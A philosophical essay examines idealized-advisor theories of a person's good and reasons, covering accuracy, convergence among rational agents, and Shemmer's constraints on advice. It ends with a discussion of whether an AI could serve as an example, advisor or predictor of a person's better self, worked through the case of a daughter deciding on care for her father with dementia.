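This does show that subjectivists need some gap between what a person now wants or thinks and what is true, but many different gaps would meet that need. If a person's good were whatever she would want after a week of fasting, she could easily be wrong about it today. We therefore can't choose which judge to consult just from the need to allow for error, whereas Sobel's appeal to accuracy at least gives us a reason to prefer the informed judge to the fasting one.

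Jurjako also has two answers to Enoch's claim that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts. The first is that the claim may be false, and he cites studies in which ordinary people's judgments about morality do not clearly assume such facts. His critic Yifan Sun thinks the studies are neutral on the question. Jurjako replies that neutrality is enough, because it allows for a theory on which reasons depend on us.

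His other answer is to grant the claim and revise how we think about reasons, as some philosophers have done with color. Another critic, Attila Tanyi, objects that nothing very important changes if colors turn out to depend on our visual systems, but reasons that depended on us might lose their authority, and we might abolish reasons instead of explaining them. Jurjako answers that his theory still relies on the idea of rationality and doesn't try to reduce it to something without norms.

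This answer is convincing for someone's reason to go to the dentist but less so for her reason not to cheat a stranger, and Sun presses the moral case. Moral reasons are supposed to apply to people whatever they happen to want. Jurjako says that moral reasons are not his main concern, but he has a hunch that moral practice would survive the discovery that no reasons apply regardless of what people want. He expects most people, most of the time, to find it reasonable to follow widely shared moral norms, but he accepts that some rational people might not, even after enough reflection.

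### Rival ways of improving the same person

Equally accurate ways of informing someone may also leave him with different desires. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Should his idealized self have read it? He may think of its effect as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say that it had shown him a better way to live.

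The ice cream test doesn't help here, because the version of him that has read the novel and the version that hasn't could picture an altruist's life and an egoist's life equally accurately and still prefer different ones. The question is how to prepare one man for one choice, not how to combine the verdicts of many lives, as in the last section.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self wants to fill the world with intricate mirrored machines, for reasons no human could understand, and thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Even if we knew how it developed from the actual Carlsmith, we could not tell from that alone whether it had discovered something precious or gone badly astray.

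The difficulty would not arise for a simple enough machine. Carlsmith describes a robot whose programmers have written the goal of maximizing paperclips into one part of its software. They could give the robot much more knowledge and check that its goal had not changed. They also would not need to imagine an improved robot to find out what this one valued, because they could just read the goal.

People don't have a part like that. Their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are a tangle, and the improved self is meant to turn the tangle into a definite set of values. A subjectivist can't require the improvement to leave the person's values unchanged, because the person has no definite set of values to compare with the result.

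We also need a way to choose between methods of improving someone. One option is to give him all the facts and ignore his own views about how to reflect. But the order in which he learns things may affect his conclusions, and the facts don't determine how much weight he should give a simple principle that conflicts with his intuitions about particular cases. Scientists can favor methods that have led to the truth before, but a subjectivist can't test methods of reflection this way, because on her view there is no truth about a person's values until she has settled on a method. The problem with the watch therefore also applies to the choice of method.

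Another option is to let the person choose the method. But he may be as torn about methods as about everything else, and he can be wrong about them too. He might happily adopt a way of reflecting until he learned that it would make him give up something he cherished. We might ask instead which method he would choose if he were idealized, but this test is circular and too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he might well see the brainwashing as an improvement.

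Most reasonable methods of idealizing a person may give the same result. Even if they don't, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of a person's plausible better selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so doing either would still be a mistake for that person. Where the better selves disagree, he thinks the person has to decide which of them to trust, and in doing so partly creates his values instead of discovering them. A friend was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self and its values.

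Letting the friend overrule his better self because it horrifies him is sensible, but it gives up most of the judge's constitutive authority, since the final verdict then depends on his actual attitudes. Enoch thought subjectivists' own concerns should have led them close to this position.

### Other people's interests

Sobel's reply is about a person's own good. He believes it extends easily to reasons for action, though he grants that subjectivism becomes more contentious outside matters of taste. Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, thinks the reply justifies at best one aspect of a theory of a person's own good and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value.

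Accuracy does sometimes make a moral difference. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows he could expect the money to save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined more vividly what saving them meant, he would want to give it away. Sobel could say that Denny's desire for the piano depends on his failure to imagine clearly what other people would lose.

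But suppose a landlord is deciding whether to evict a family so he can raise the rent. He has a perfect forecast, which includes what the children will feel on their first night in a shelter, and he still wants the money. His desire is for the actual outcome, just as a preference for vanilla is for the actual flavor. The family is equally well informed and wants to stay. In the ice cream test, the taster's preference settles the matter because she is the one who will eat the ice cream. Several people have to live with the result of the eviction, and we can't learn from a more accurate forecast whose preference should settle it or how to weigh their preferences.

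An impartial judge could weigh them, but impartiality is not the same as accuracy. The landlord makes no mistake about ordinary facts by caring more about his income than about other people's children. A subjectivist can't justify making the judge impartial by saying that the landlord is wrong about how much the children matter, because on her view that depends on the judge. Sobel's reply therefore justifies informing a moral judge but not making the judge impartial, and impartiality was central to Firth's ideal observer.

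Kauppinen offers a different reason for idealizing, which he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate reactions get into what they themselves consider trouble. They quarrel, get bored, ruin their health and choose garish wallpaper. They learn to trust some points of view more than others because doing so keeps them out of trouble, and the best point of view depends on the kind of trouble. A person needs the point of view of something like an ideal advisor for her long-term interests, an experienced and unprejudiced critic for matters of taste, and an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator for living with other people. A pop star may therefore deserve admiration from the critic for her clothes but none from the spectator because of how she treats her assistants.

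This answers Enoch without assuming any independent moral facts, because people already want to avoid the trouble. It also explains why the squash player's judge should be calm, which the ice cream test could not. People who act on rage tend to regret it, and we can see that without thinking rage is inaccurate.

It is less clear that everyone has the problem impartiality is meant to solve. If the landlord's tenants can't fight back or damage his reputation, his partiality may cause him no trouble. Kauppinen describes the function of moral evaluation more broadly, as avoiding conflict between people with competing goals in a way that doesn't depend on luck or unusual circumstances. People in general have good reason to want this, but a landlord who does well without it can still ask why he should judge himself from a point of view that solves other people's problems. Animals and people not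 yet born can't quarrel with anyone, so the need to avoid quarrels gives little reason to extend the spectator's sympathy to them.

In his later book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch gives a further argument against treating moral disputes as conflicts of mere preference. If two friends want different flavors and can afford only one tub, it is reasonable for them to toss a coin. But if the landlord's sister thinks the eviction would be wrong, it would be strange for her to offer to toss a coin. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, resist the conclusion that such differences favor independent moral facts, because people sometimes stand firm on preferences too. If a woman wants to keep both her kidneys and someone else wants one of them, nobody thinks she should toss a coin.

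The sister can care enough about the family to refuse to compromise even if subjectivism is true, but the landlord can refuse just as firmly. If both are fully informed and each wants what their better self would want, the ice cream test gives us no reason to take her side.

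## What makes an advisor's wishes good advice for someone else

A landlord can know exactly what an eviction would do to a family and still want to evict them. An advisor could also know everything about a person and still want something for her that would do her no good. A+ knows how each option would turn out for A, but still needs some way of getting from those facts to a wish about what A should do. Shemmer argues that this has to come mainly from what A already wants. Michael Smith hoped that it would come from reason, because all fully rational agents would want the same things.

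Shemmer imagines an A+ who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A. We would more naturally conclude that A+ has a perverse wish to see A suffer than that hard work is good for A. Defenders of the advice model trust A+ to mean well because he and A are in some sense the same person. But they also say that what suits A+ may not suit A. A+ therefore has to adjust his own desires to fit A, and the model has no account of how he does this.

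Perhaps A+ should want for A whatever he wants for himself, except for things that A wouldn't enjoy. An A+ with a trained palate would then want expensive wine for himself, but not for an A who wouldn't enjoy it. Shemmer objects that this rule relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being, which the theory is supposed to explain. Requiring A+ to be benevolent has the same problem. Being benevolent toward someone means trying to promote her well-being, so it is circular to explain A's well-being as whatever a benevolent A+ would want for her. Requiring A+ to be rational doesn't help either, if that only means being good at achieving his own goals.

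The circle is a problem only for a judge with constitutive authority. Patients can reasonably want a benevolent doctor, because their health doesn't consist in what the doctor wants for them.

A+ also has to decide how far to allow for A's failings. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) changes the squash example so that the loser is very likely, but not certain, to hit her opponent if she goes over to him. Knowing the odds, A+ would want her to leave, even if she would have shaken his hand. Strandberg finds it less plausible that she should leave, since she is able to do better. Two advisors who agree about the odds could still want different things for her if one is cautious and the other trusts her more.

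A's ignorance raises a similar question. *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought* (Jackson 2024) describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs. The first will very probably bring a partial recovery. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill him, and she can't find out which is which. Her fully informed self would want her to give the drug that cures. Jackson thinks she ought to give the first drug, although it is the only one she can be sure her informed self would not choose. Smith distinguishes what a person has reason to do given all the facts from what she has reason to do given her evidence, and his book *The Moral Problem* is about what she has reason to do given all the facts. If A+ could speak to the doctor, A+ could tell her which drug cures. But in the theory A+ only has wishes about what A does, so we need to know what A+ should assume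 about how much A knows.

### Four readings of Railton's formula

Shemmer looks for an answer by asking what A+ wants to happen in A's mind. In his milder version of Williams's example, A is about to drink what he takes to be gin, but the glass holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. Shemmer considers four readings of Railton's formula. Something, x, is good for A if and only if:

- *Plain*: A+, thinking about A's situation, would want A to want x.
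- *Informed*: A+ would want A to want x, imagining that A had all of A+'s information.
- *Disclosed*: A+ would want A to want x, assuming that A knew A+ wanted this.
- *Justified*: A+ could reasonably want A to want x on the same assumption, because A+ could justify the change to A or to someone A could trust.

On the plain reading, A+ wants A to stop wanting the drink. But A has learned nothing new and still believes that it is gin, so this sudden change of mind would make no sense to him. Shemmer thinks it is unreasonable for A+ to wish this on A unless the alternative is even worse. One might reply that the wish only expresses what is good for A, and nobody has to carry it out. Shemmer answers that if A's good depends on what A+ would want, we can't explain why A+ wants something by saying that it is good for A.

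This may be hasty, because Railton's formula also covers what A+ would want A to *pursue*. A+ could want A to put the glass down because the phone rang, without any strange change of mind. But we still wouldn't know what A+ ought to want for A in other cases.

The informed reading makes A's change of mind understandable, but only by making A almost identical to A+, when the advice model was supposed to keep their interests separate. On the disclosed reading, A can change his mind because he learns what A+ wants and trusts him. But this reading still sets no standard for A+'s wishes. An A+ who wanted A to suffer would pass the test if A were trusting enough.

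The justified reading adds two constraints. The *reasonability constraint* requires A+ to have good reason to want A to have the desire. The *minimal autonomy constraint* rules out any advice that A could not reasonably accept even in principle. A doesn't have to understand the justification himself, as long as someone he reasonably trusts could. Shemmer says that advice without such a justification "becomes an imposition". A+ may recommend something that would reduce A's autonomy, provided he can justify the loss.

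Shemmer also requires the procedure to give a definite answer, because a theory that defines A's good by a procedure leaves that good unspecified if the procedure has no result.

Unlike benevolence, these constraints don't mention well-being, so they avoid the circle. But they constrain what A+ could say to A, whereas Railton's theory is about what A+ wants. (Tubert's argument about sincere advice has the same gap.) An A+ who cared nothing for A's autonomy could be fully informed and perfectly rational by Railton's standards, so Shemmer has added something to the theory.

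### What the advisor could justify

Suppose A receives a message that claims to come from A+. If it says that his glass holds petrol, he can have the contents tested, and he wants to stay alive, so A+ can easily justify the warning. But suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and the message tells him to want vanilla. Shemmer thinks A+ can't justify this. Tasting vanilla caused A+ to prefer it, but A can't reason his way to that preference from anything he wants now.

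Shemmer argues that even if A would prefer vanilla too if he tried it, this does not make vanilla good for him. On a desire-based theory, vanilla is good for A+ because A+ prefers it, and A has no such preference. If we say instead that A wants pleasure and vanilla would give him more of it, we are again using the notion of pleasure that the theory should explain.

Sobel's later paper on idealization took the opposite view, that a man's own tastes already connect him with a flavor he has never tried. This seems more plausible. People actually want to enjoy their food, even if philosophers disagree about what enjoyment is, just as someone can want gold without being able to say what gold is. But this defense of vanilla relies on something A already wants, so it supports Shemmer's more general claim about where the advice has to come from.

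Shemmer also thinks that A must be able to check the connection with what he wants. Suppose A once felt a particular delight and would like to feel it again, and A+ reports that mangoes produce it. Nobody can compare the two feelings, so Shemmer denies that A has good reason to believe the report. In a more serious example, A is gay, and his A+ has become disgusted by homosexuality after trying a relationship with a woman. A+ says that A already knows the kinds of delight and disgust A+ now feels, and that A wants to feel the delight again and avoid the disgust. It would be unreasonable for A to change his life because of this report.

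That is surely right about the second example, but A could just eat a mango. If he likes it, it hardly matters whether A+ described the feeling correctly. The two cases differ in how much A would have to give up to find out, and a good advisor could take that into account.

A+'s own preferences are no firmer a basis for advice, because even A+ doesn't know what the next moment of his life will be like. If his wishes for A changed whenever his own tastes did, A's good would have no definite content. Shemmer concludes that A+ should base his advice on A's aims and on facts that other people could check.

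This explains his verdict on the religious conversion, which the information permitted but did not require. A+ can't justify his wish that A convert just by describing how the world looks to him now. He might be able to justify it if A already longed for peace of mind and a friend A trusted had found it in the same faith. So converting could be good for one unbeliever and not for another, even if both would be equally happy afterwards.

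### Films and prejudices

Shemmer thinks the justified reading is the best of the four but still conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. In one example, A is in the mood for an action film and goes to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama, and most people would say it would have been better for him. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have required him to change his mind, since the Bond film was just what he wanted. A+ therefore could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama.

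In another example, A is a man who hates gay people, liberals and intellectuals. His A+ spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, loses his prejudices and wants to move to San Francisco. A+ thinks A would be much happier without his hatreds, and most readers will agree. But A would conclude that the isolation had driven A+ mad, and nobody A trusts would tell him otherwise.

The film is the weaker example because a friend could point out that the last three action films A saw bored him, and A presumably wants to enjoy his evening. The prejudiced man is a harder case because his prejudices also determine whom he trusts. To call his distrust of liberals unreasonable, we would need a standard of reasonable trust that didn't come from his own attitudes.

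The case also closely resembles that of the gay man whose A+ has come to despise homosexuality. In each, an experience changes A+'s feelings, and A+ wants A to change too. Most of us think only the prejudiced man should listen to his A+. We can't explain the difference just by A+'s greater knowledge or the fact that experience changed him, because both are present in each case. We seem to be relying on a view about which outlook is better.

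Shemmer leaves readers to choose between giving up the theory and revising their idea of well-being. On the revised idea, a person's good depends only on what she now wants and what she has good reason to come to want, given information that is publicly available at least in principle. Losing his prejudices would then not be good for the prejudiced man, which is a serious drawback of the revision.

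### If every advisor wanted the same things

Smith's view would avoid this problem. If all fully rational agents ended up with the same desires, A+'s wishes would not be just one person's preferences, and at least one of the two changed advisors would have made a mistake. Williams gave no such guarantee. In *Internal and external reasons*, he defined internal reasons as relative to the agent's own motivations. Owen Wingrave has no reason to join the army, but a cousin who loved military life might have one.

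In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that there could be no reasons at all without convergence. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) answers two arguments for this claim. One is that if reasons are relative, people who seem to disagree about them are talking past each other, like people from different cultures arguing about what is polite. Sobel replies that two people can still disagree about Owen's reasons, because they can disagree about what Owen would want if he deliberated well, just as they might disagree about what red wine does to his body.

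Smith also argues that people's starting desires are arbitrary, and that arbitrary facts can't justify anything. Sobel points out that Smith's opponents reject the second claim. Someone's taste for chocolate ice cream may be arbitrary, but it still gives her enough reason to order it. On Smith's view, if rational agents turned out to disagree, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and he seems right.

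The worry about arbitrariness is more convincing when applied to moral reasons, as Overton points out in discussing Smith's 1995 paper. Overton adds that Smith's argument still allows moral reasons that all members of a group share but outsiders don't.

Smith did not expect rational agents to like the same drinks. He counted such tastes among a person's circumstances, so rational agents could still agree about what anyone with a given taste has reason to do. Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes but not with what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants to avoid cruelty even if he comes to want to be cruel. Convergence would require rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and then to have the same ideals. They would have to agree about much more than morality. Some people, for example,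 want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, without thinking that reason requires it of anyone else.

Even full convergence would not make one advisor as good as another in every case. Smith's agents agree in the way two people agree when each wants the larger slice of cake for themselves. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, imagines two parents whose children are drowning, with only one life preserver between them. Both parents' better selves may agree that parents should save their own children. But each wants a different child to be saved, so neither parent should just ask what the other's better self wants to happen. To give good advice, the other's better self would have to ask what she would want in this parent's place.

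Howard proposes that rational agents converge on aims that include the first person, such as the aim that *my* child be saved. This explains how the parents can agree and still compete for the life preserver.

### Whether reasoning would bring people together

Smith thought rational agents would converge because, when they deliberate, they try to make their desires more general and coherent, as well as correcting their beliefs and finding means to their ends. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gives an example that fits Smith's view. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, find none they are willing to defend, and come to want everyone to flourish.

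Hubin doubts that this would work from every starting point. Someone who wants other people to suffer, for its own sake, could make that desire more general and coherent too. Deliberation might even make people disagree more. Two people who disagree slightly about income tax might become a radical egalitarian and a believer in free markets, each by finding a general principle that fits his original desires. Hubin also thinks it almost certain that there could be two equally good ways to make a single set of desires coherent. If so, the same person could have two better selves who both reasoned perfectly and still disagreed.

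It is also unclear why more coherent desires should be better ones. Hubin imagines liking strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. Liking all the berries and neither of the citrus fruits would be more coherent, but it is hard to see what mistake someone with the original tastes is making.

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, asks what makes deliberation sound. If soundness depended on a person's present desires, someone could make a hopeless method sound just by wanting to use it. One such method is acting only on false beliefs, which is hopeless because it requires true beliefs about which of one's beliefs are false. Getting people what they want doesn't make a method sound either, because they can get what they want by blundering.

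Suppose that what counts as sound deliberation doesn't depend on the person's desires. Lillehammer argues that everyone then has reason to deliberate in certain ways, whatever they want. Since deliberating is an action, this is already an external reason for action. The advice model doesn't avoid the problem. On that model, a man who is too unimaginative to deliberate well can still have reasons, because they depend on what a more imaginative version of him would want him to do. But standards that don't come from the man's desires then help determine what that better self wants for him.

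The step from a correct method to a reason to use it is questionable. There is a correct way to add a column of figures, but someone who doesn't care about the total may have no reason to add it. Lillehammer considers treating the standards as part of the theory of belief, but replies that a person with no reason to reason well plausibly has no reason to deliberate one way rather than another. An internalist could accept this and still use the standards to define A+. But Lillehammer's argument still shows that A's desires can't determine the advice on their own, because something else has to determine what counts as improving them.

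In *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, Lillehammer doubts that any satisfactory account of reasons can do without normative facts that are independent of our responses. If he is right, this also counts against the revisionary theories that Enoch was willing to allow.

Smith also appealed to history, since moral argument has often produced agreement, even in disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, from arguments aimed at people who were poorly placed to object or already shared the arguer's moral vocabulary, or from a persuasive manner. A great deal of it also rested on religious authority, yet Smith himself hoped for progress as religious belief declined. To support convergence, Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led very different cultures to agree.

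### What Smith now thinks

In 2024, Smith conceded that his argument for convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his own moral beliefs as coherent as possible and carefully considers the other's premises. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another. We couldn't say which of them reasoned from credible premises without already knowing what is desirable, but Smith was trying to explain what is desirable by the conclusions ideal reasoners reach. He had once hoped to exclude bad reasoners as victims of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits he couldn't define these faults without assuming the right answers.

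He also thinks he was wrong to require convergence about everything. Different ideal agents may want to live very different lives, and he no longer sees anything wrong with reasons that depend on such differences.

Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A good parasite, for instance, succeeds in living off its host. Agents act on their desires and their beliefs about how to satisfy them, so Smith ranks them by how well they do this. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning she would still do so if circumstances were different.

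If an ideal agent's desires are simply A's desires made coherent, her success in satisfying them is fragile, because she may later want things that conflict with what she wants now, and other agents may get in her way. Smith thinks her success would be more robust if all ideal agents also had what he calls the desires to help and not to interfere. They would want everyone to have the abilities and knowledge needed to satisfy their desires, and they would want not to interfere with anyone's doing so, as long as that person's success didn't require interfering with others. He proposes that anyone who lacks these two desires is open to rational criticism, and that an ideal agent's companions are ideal too.

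If this is right, all ideal agents converge on these two desires, and everyone has the corresponding moral reasons, whatever else they want. A's other reasons still depend on her own desires. So anyone's better self could advise A about the general duties to help and not to interfere, but for most of her other choices it would still matter whose better self advised her.

The two desires are also a partial answer to Shemmer. An A+ who wants A to be able to get what she wants, and doesn't want to interfere with her, is benevolent in a sense that doesn't presuppose a notion of well-being. He could hardly want A to suffer for no reason. If he had converted to a religion, he would have to weigh his wish that A join him against his desire not to interfere.

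It is less clear that only these desires would make agents' success robust. If every ideal agent wanted to do whatever the oldest of them wanted, they might interfere with one another just as rarely. Smith could reply that they would then have little chance to pursue their own desires, but he would need to show that this makes them worse agents. He admits he has not shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

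The two desires are also vague. The landlord interferes with the family by evicting them, but the family also keeps him from getting the higher rent by staying. Smith accepts that people will need social rules, and perhaps more philosophy, to settle what counts as helping or interfering and how much each matters.

In footnote 11, Smith imagines a man who wants only pleasure and the absence of pain. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but the chocolate is in front of him, and he can resist it only by pinching himself. His better self, who is not tempted, would eat the apple, so on the example model the man has most reason to eat it too. On the advice model, what he has most reason to do depends on how much the pinch would hurt, because his better self wants him to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. If the pinch would hurt too much, he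 should eat the chocolate.

This supports the advice model, but in the example A+ has the same single aim as A and only has to work out the costs. Shemmer's problem arises when A and A+ have different aims.

### What would settle the question

Smith's original claim was about every possible rational agent. He points out that if everyone who actually existed wanted only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, because there could have been people who all wanted something else. To prove the claim, a philosopher would have to describe correct deliberation without mentioning its results, and then show that it leads to the same desires from any starting point. A single possible agent who deliberated correctly and ended up with different desires would refute it.

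No experiment on actual people could settle this directly. If a thousand volunteers spent a year learning the facts and debating, and then agreed, the cause might be human nature rather than reason. Hubin notes that humans may start with similar desires and may be inclined to seek consensus. If the volunteers disagreed, Smith's defenders could say that they were still ignorant or confused about something. Research could test the historical part of Smith's case, for example by examining how far arguments, rather than force or self-interest, changed people's minds about slavery. But even if arguments alone changed their minds, human nature might still explain why those arguments persuaded them.

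Hubin's lover of suffering looks like a counterexample to the original claim, unless someone can find a mistake in his reasoning. On Smith's new view, he might make no mistake about facts or coherence and still fall short as an agent, because he doesn't want to help anyone. Whether he counts against convergence then depends on whether Smith is right about what makes an agent ideal.

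## Whether an AI can stand in for the better self

On Smith's new view, it still matters for most choices whose better self gives the advice. Nobody can consult their better self, though they can consult an AI that has read far more than they have. But the AI isn't a version of them, and it may not be able to advise them as their better self would.

Suppose a woman has looked after her father at home since he developed dementia two years ago. He wanders at night and has twice left the gas on. She works full time, sleeps badly and shouts at him more often than she would like. A nearby care home has a vacant room and wants an answer by Friday. Before he became ill, her father made her promise never to put him in a home.

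An AI could help the daughter in three roles:

- *Example*: it shows her what it would do in her place, and she copies it.
- *Advisor*: it tells her what it wants or recommends her to do.
- *Predictor*: it works out what she would want herself to do if she were better informed and thought more clearly.

Using the AI as an example or as an advisor matches Smith's two models, except that the AI takes the place of A+. If the AI is instead a predictor, A+ is still an improved version of the daughter, and the AI only reports what A+ would want.

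### Copying what an AI would do

People often ask themselves what someone they admire would do. Giubilini and Savulescu suggested that a more advanced version of their artificial moral advisor could help by telling users what "moral paragons or leaders" had chosen in similar situations.

People can also ask a language model what it would do itself. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers asked a model how much of £97 to give to charity, both as if it were the participant and as the participant's advisor. It chose the full amount in all 20 queries in each role. But a language model has no living expenses, and a good advisor would want to know about the participant's before answering.

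An AI that ran the daughter's house in her place would not need to sleep or go to work, and it would not lose its temper. It would probably keep her father at home and honor the promise. If she copied it, she might fall ill or hurt him within a few months. She would be like Smith's squash player if the player walked over to shake hands because her calm self would.

A human paragon is a safer example, because human beings get tired too. Suppose the software reports that an admired woman nursed her husband at home for nine years. The daughter learns that this is possible, but the woman may have had money for a night nurse, or a husband who slept through the night. The daughter can't learn much from the example until she works out which differences matter, which is most of what she has to do to reach a decision.

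She could ask the AI to imagine having her job, her temper and her lack of sleep. If it then does what a person in that state would do, it may shout at her father too. If it does what such a person would be wise to do, it is really giving her advice.

### Asking an AI for advice

Giubilini and Savulescu designed their advisor for people who fall short of their own standards. They describe people as poor processors of information, poor judges and poor agents, and the daughter could be all of these. She doesn't know how many staff the home has on duty at night. She believes that families should share burdens fairly but has never applied this to her brother. She resolves on Sunday to visit the home but still hasn't gone by Wednesday.

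Few people could type in a moral theory, so the software might begin by asking her what she thinks is right in various situations and infer rules from her answers. She might say that a promise to a parent counts heavily unless keeping it puts someone in danger. The software would then gather facts, such as what a night carer costs and how often people at her father's stage get hurt at home. It would estimate the likely results of each option and rank the options by how well they fit her rules. It might rank a night carer first, the care home second, and carrying on as before third.

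Users could also share the software with people close to them, so that it took those people's values into account. Her father could have recorded his wishes while he was well. Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine connecting the software to sensors that detect bodily states likely to distort a decision. They mention a study that linked low blood sugar to aggression between partners. In her case, the software might suggest that she eat before she calls her brother.

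Shemmer worried that A+ might want to see the daughter suffer. This advisor can't want that, because it has no wishes of its own about what she should do. But because it works from her criteria, it has little basis for telling her that they are wrong. If she believed that unmarried daughters owe their parents their whole lives, it would help her live that way.

Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice can make people reconsider. Someone who asks for strictly utilitarian advice might be told to give half his income to charity, decide to give a third, and adopt a milder form of utilitarianism. This seems right, but it depends on the advice being surprising, and a daughter who already expects to sacrifice everything will not be surprised when the software's advice is the same.

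They also propose that a panel of moral experts install "moral filters" that users can't change, so that the software would never recommend killing or stealing, for example. They accept that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where stealing is right. Within these limits, experts could prepare versions for particular outlooks. A Catholic who wants to live by her faith but is unsure what it requires could choose a version instructed by Catholic experts.

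Giubilini and Savulescu admit that if judging something to be right partly consists in feeling approval, as followers of Hume believe, the user has to provide that feeling, because the software can't. The daughter might accept every step of the argument for the care home and still feel that signing the form was a betrayal.

### Asking an AI what one's better self would want

The best-known proposal for a predictor is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would have asked for if he had known, as opposed to what he decided.

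In a comment on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Yudkowsky outlined how an AI might find a person's volition. It would first build a model that accurately predicts her decisions. It would then separate what she ultimately values from what she believes, replace her beliefs with its own better-informed ones, and run the model again. If the daughter wrongly believes that the home leaves its residents in front of a television all day, the AI would correct that belief in the model and see what she would then want.

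He admitted that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that getting coherent advice from it would not be easy. Separating values from beliefs seems especially doubtful. When the daughter thinks "a home is no place for him", she may be predicting that he would be uncomfortable there, expressing loyalty, or both.

Under the 2004 proposal, the predictor would also do more than correct people's beliefs. It would predict what they would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, the daughter may want her father out of the house partly because he belittled her as a child. If she would be ashamed to act on that grudge, the predictor should predict what she would want without it.

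Yudkowsky describes three things that can make a volition hard to act on. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they suit the daughter's case well:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. It is short if she would agree as soon as someone told her about the home's night nurse. It is longer if she would need months of argument to see that caring for someone doesn't mean doing everything oneself. It is longest if she would find the volition incomprehensible.
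- *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. What she ends up wanting may depend on which nurse happens to show her around.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If she moves her father she may want him back, and if she keeps him at home she may wish she had taken the room.

Yudkowsky thought that distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than a warning not to. If people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that might not be a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be a good reason to stop people from destroying it. By the same rule, the daughter should take a puzzling warning against signing the contract more seriously than puzzling advice to move to the coast with her father. The rule is sensible when waiting is safe, but it is less helpful when refusing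 the room would leave her confused father alone with a gas stove.

He wasn't designing a personal advisor, and he saw extrapolating humanity's wishes only as a starting point, which the AI could replace if people would want that. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* concerns what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and knew themselves perfectly. It predicts that they would agree on some matters, such as not being turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings.

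The personal version comes from a post by crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser, who thought that extrapolating humanity might require extrapolating individuals first. In an earlier paper, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics. The post distinguishes an idealized self, which has certain perfections, from an extrapolated self, which is whatever the person would become through a particular process and need not be ideal. The daughter could therefore ask what she would want after a weekend's sleep and two visits to the home. Such a prediction leaves out much that a perfect judge would know, but she could understand it and partly check it.

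Some systems predict what a different person would say. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a single medical ethicist. For each training case, she scored the possible responses on four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained all her answers and applied it to new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would tell the daughter what one ethicist would advise, and she would still need a reason to trust that ethicist.

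In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) used the allocation of donated kidneys to illustrate a hybrid method that combines stated moral principles with learning from people's judgments. They hoped that AI could help people avoid errors due to ignorance, confusion and bias. If the system predicts what people would judge without those errors, it is closer than MedEthEx was to predicting the judgments of their better selves.

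### A stranger with only reports

Rosati's objection was about improved human beings, so applying it to software extends it. It seems strongest against an AI that serves as an example. The daughter's fully informed self may be a stranger to her, but it started from her life. The AI never made the promise, has no father and would lose nothing whichever way it chose. She has no reason to care what it would do unless she can learn from its conduct about something she already cares about.

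An artificial moral advisor is less open to the objection because it works from the daughter's own principles. The objection still applies wherever someone else's judgment is involved, as with the experts' filters. It could also apply if the software derived her rules from answers she gave at two in the morning and no longer accepts.

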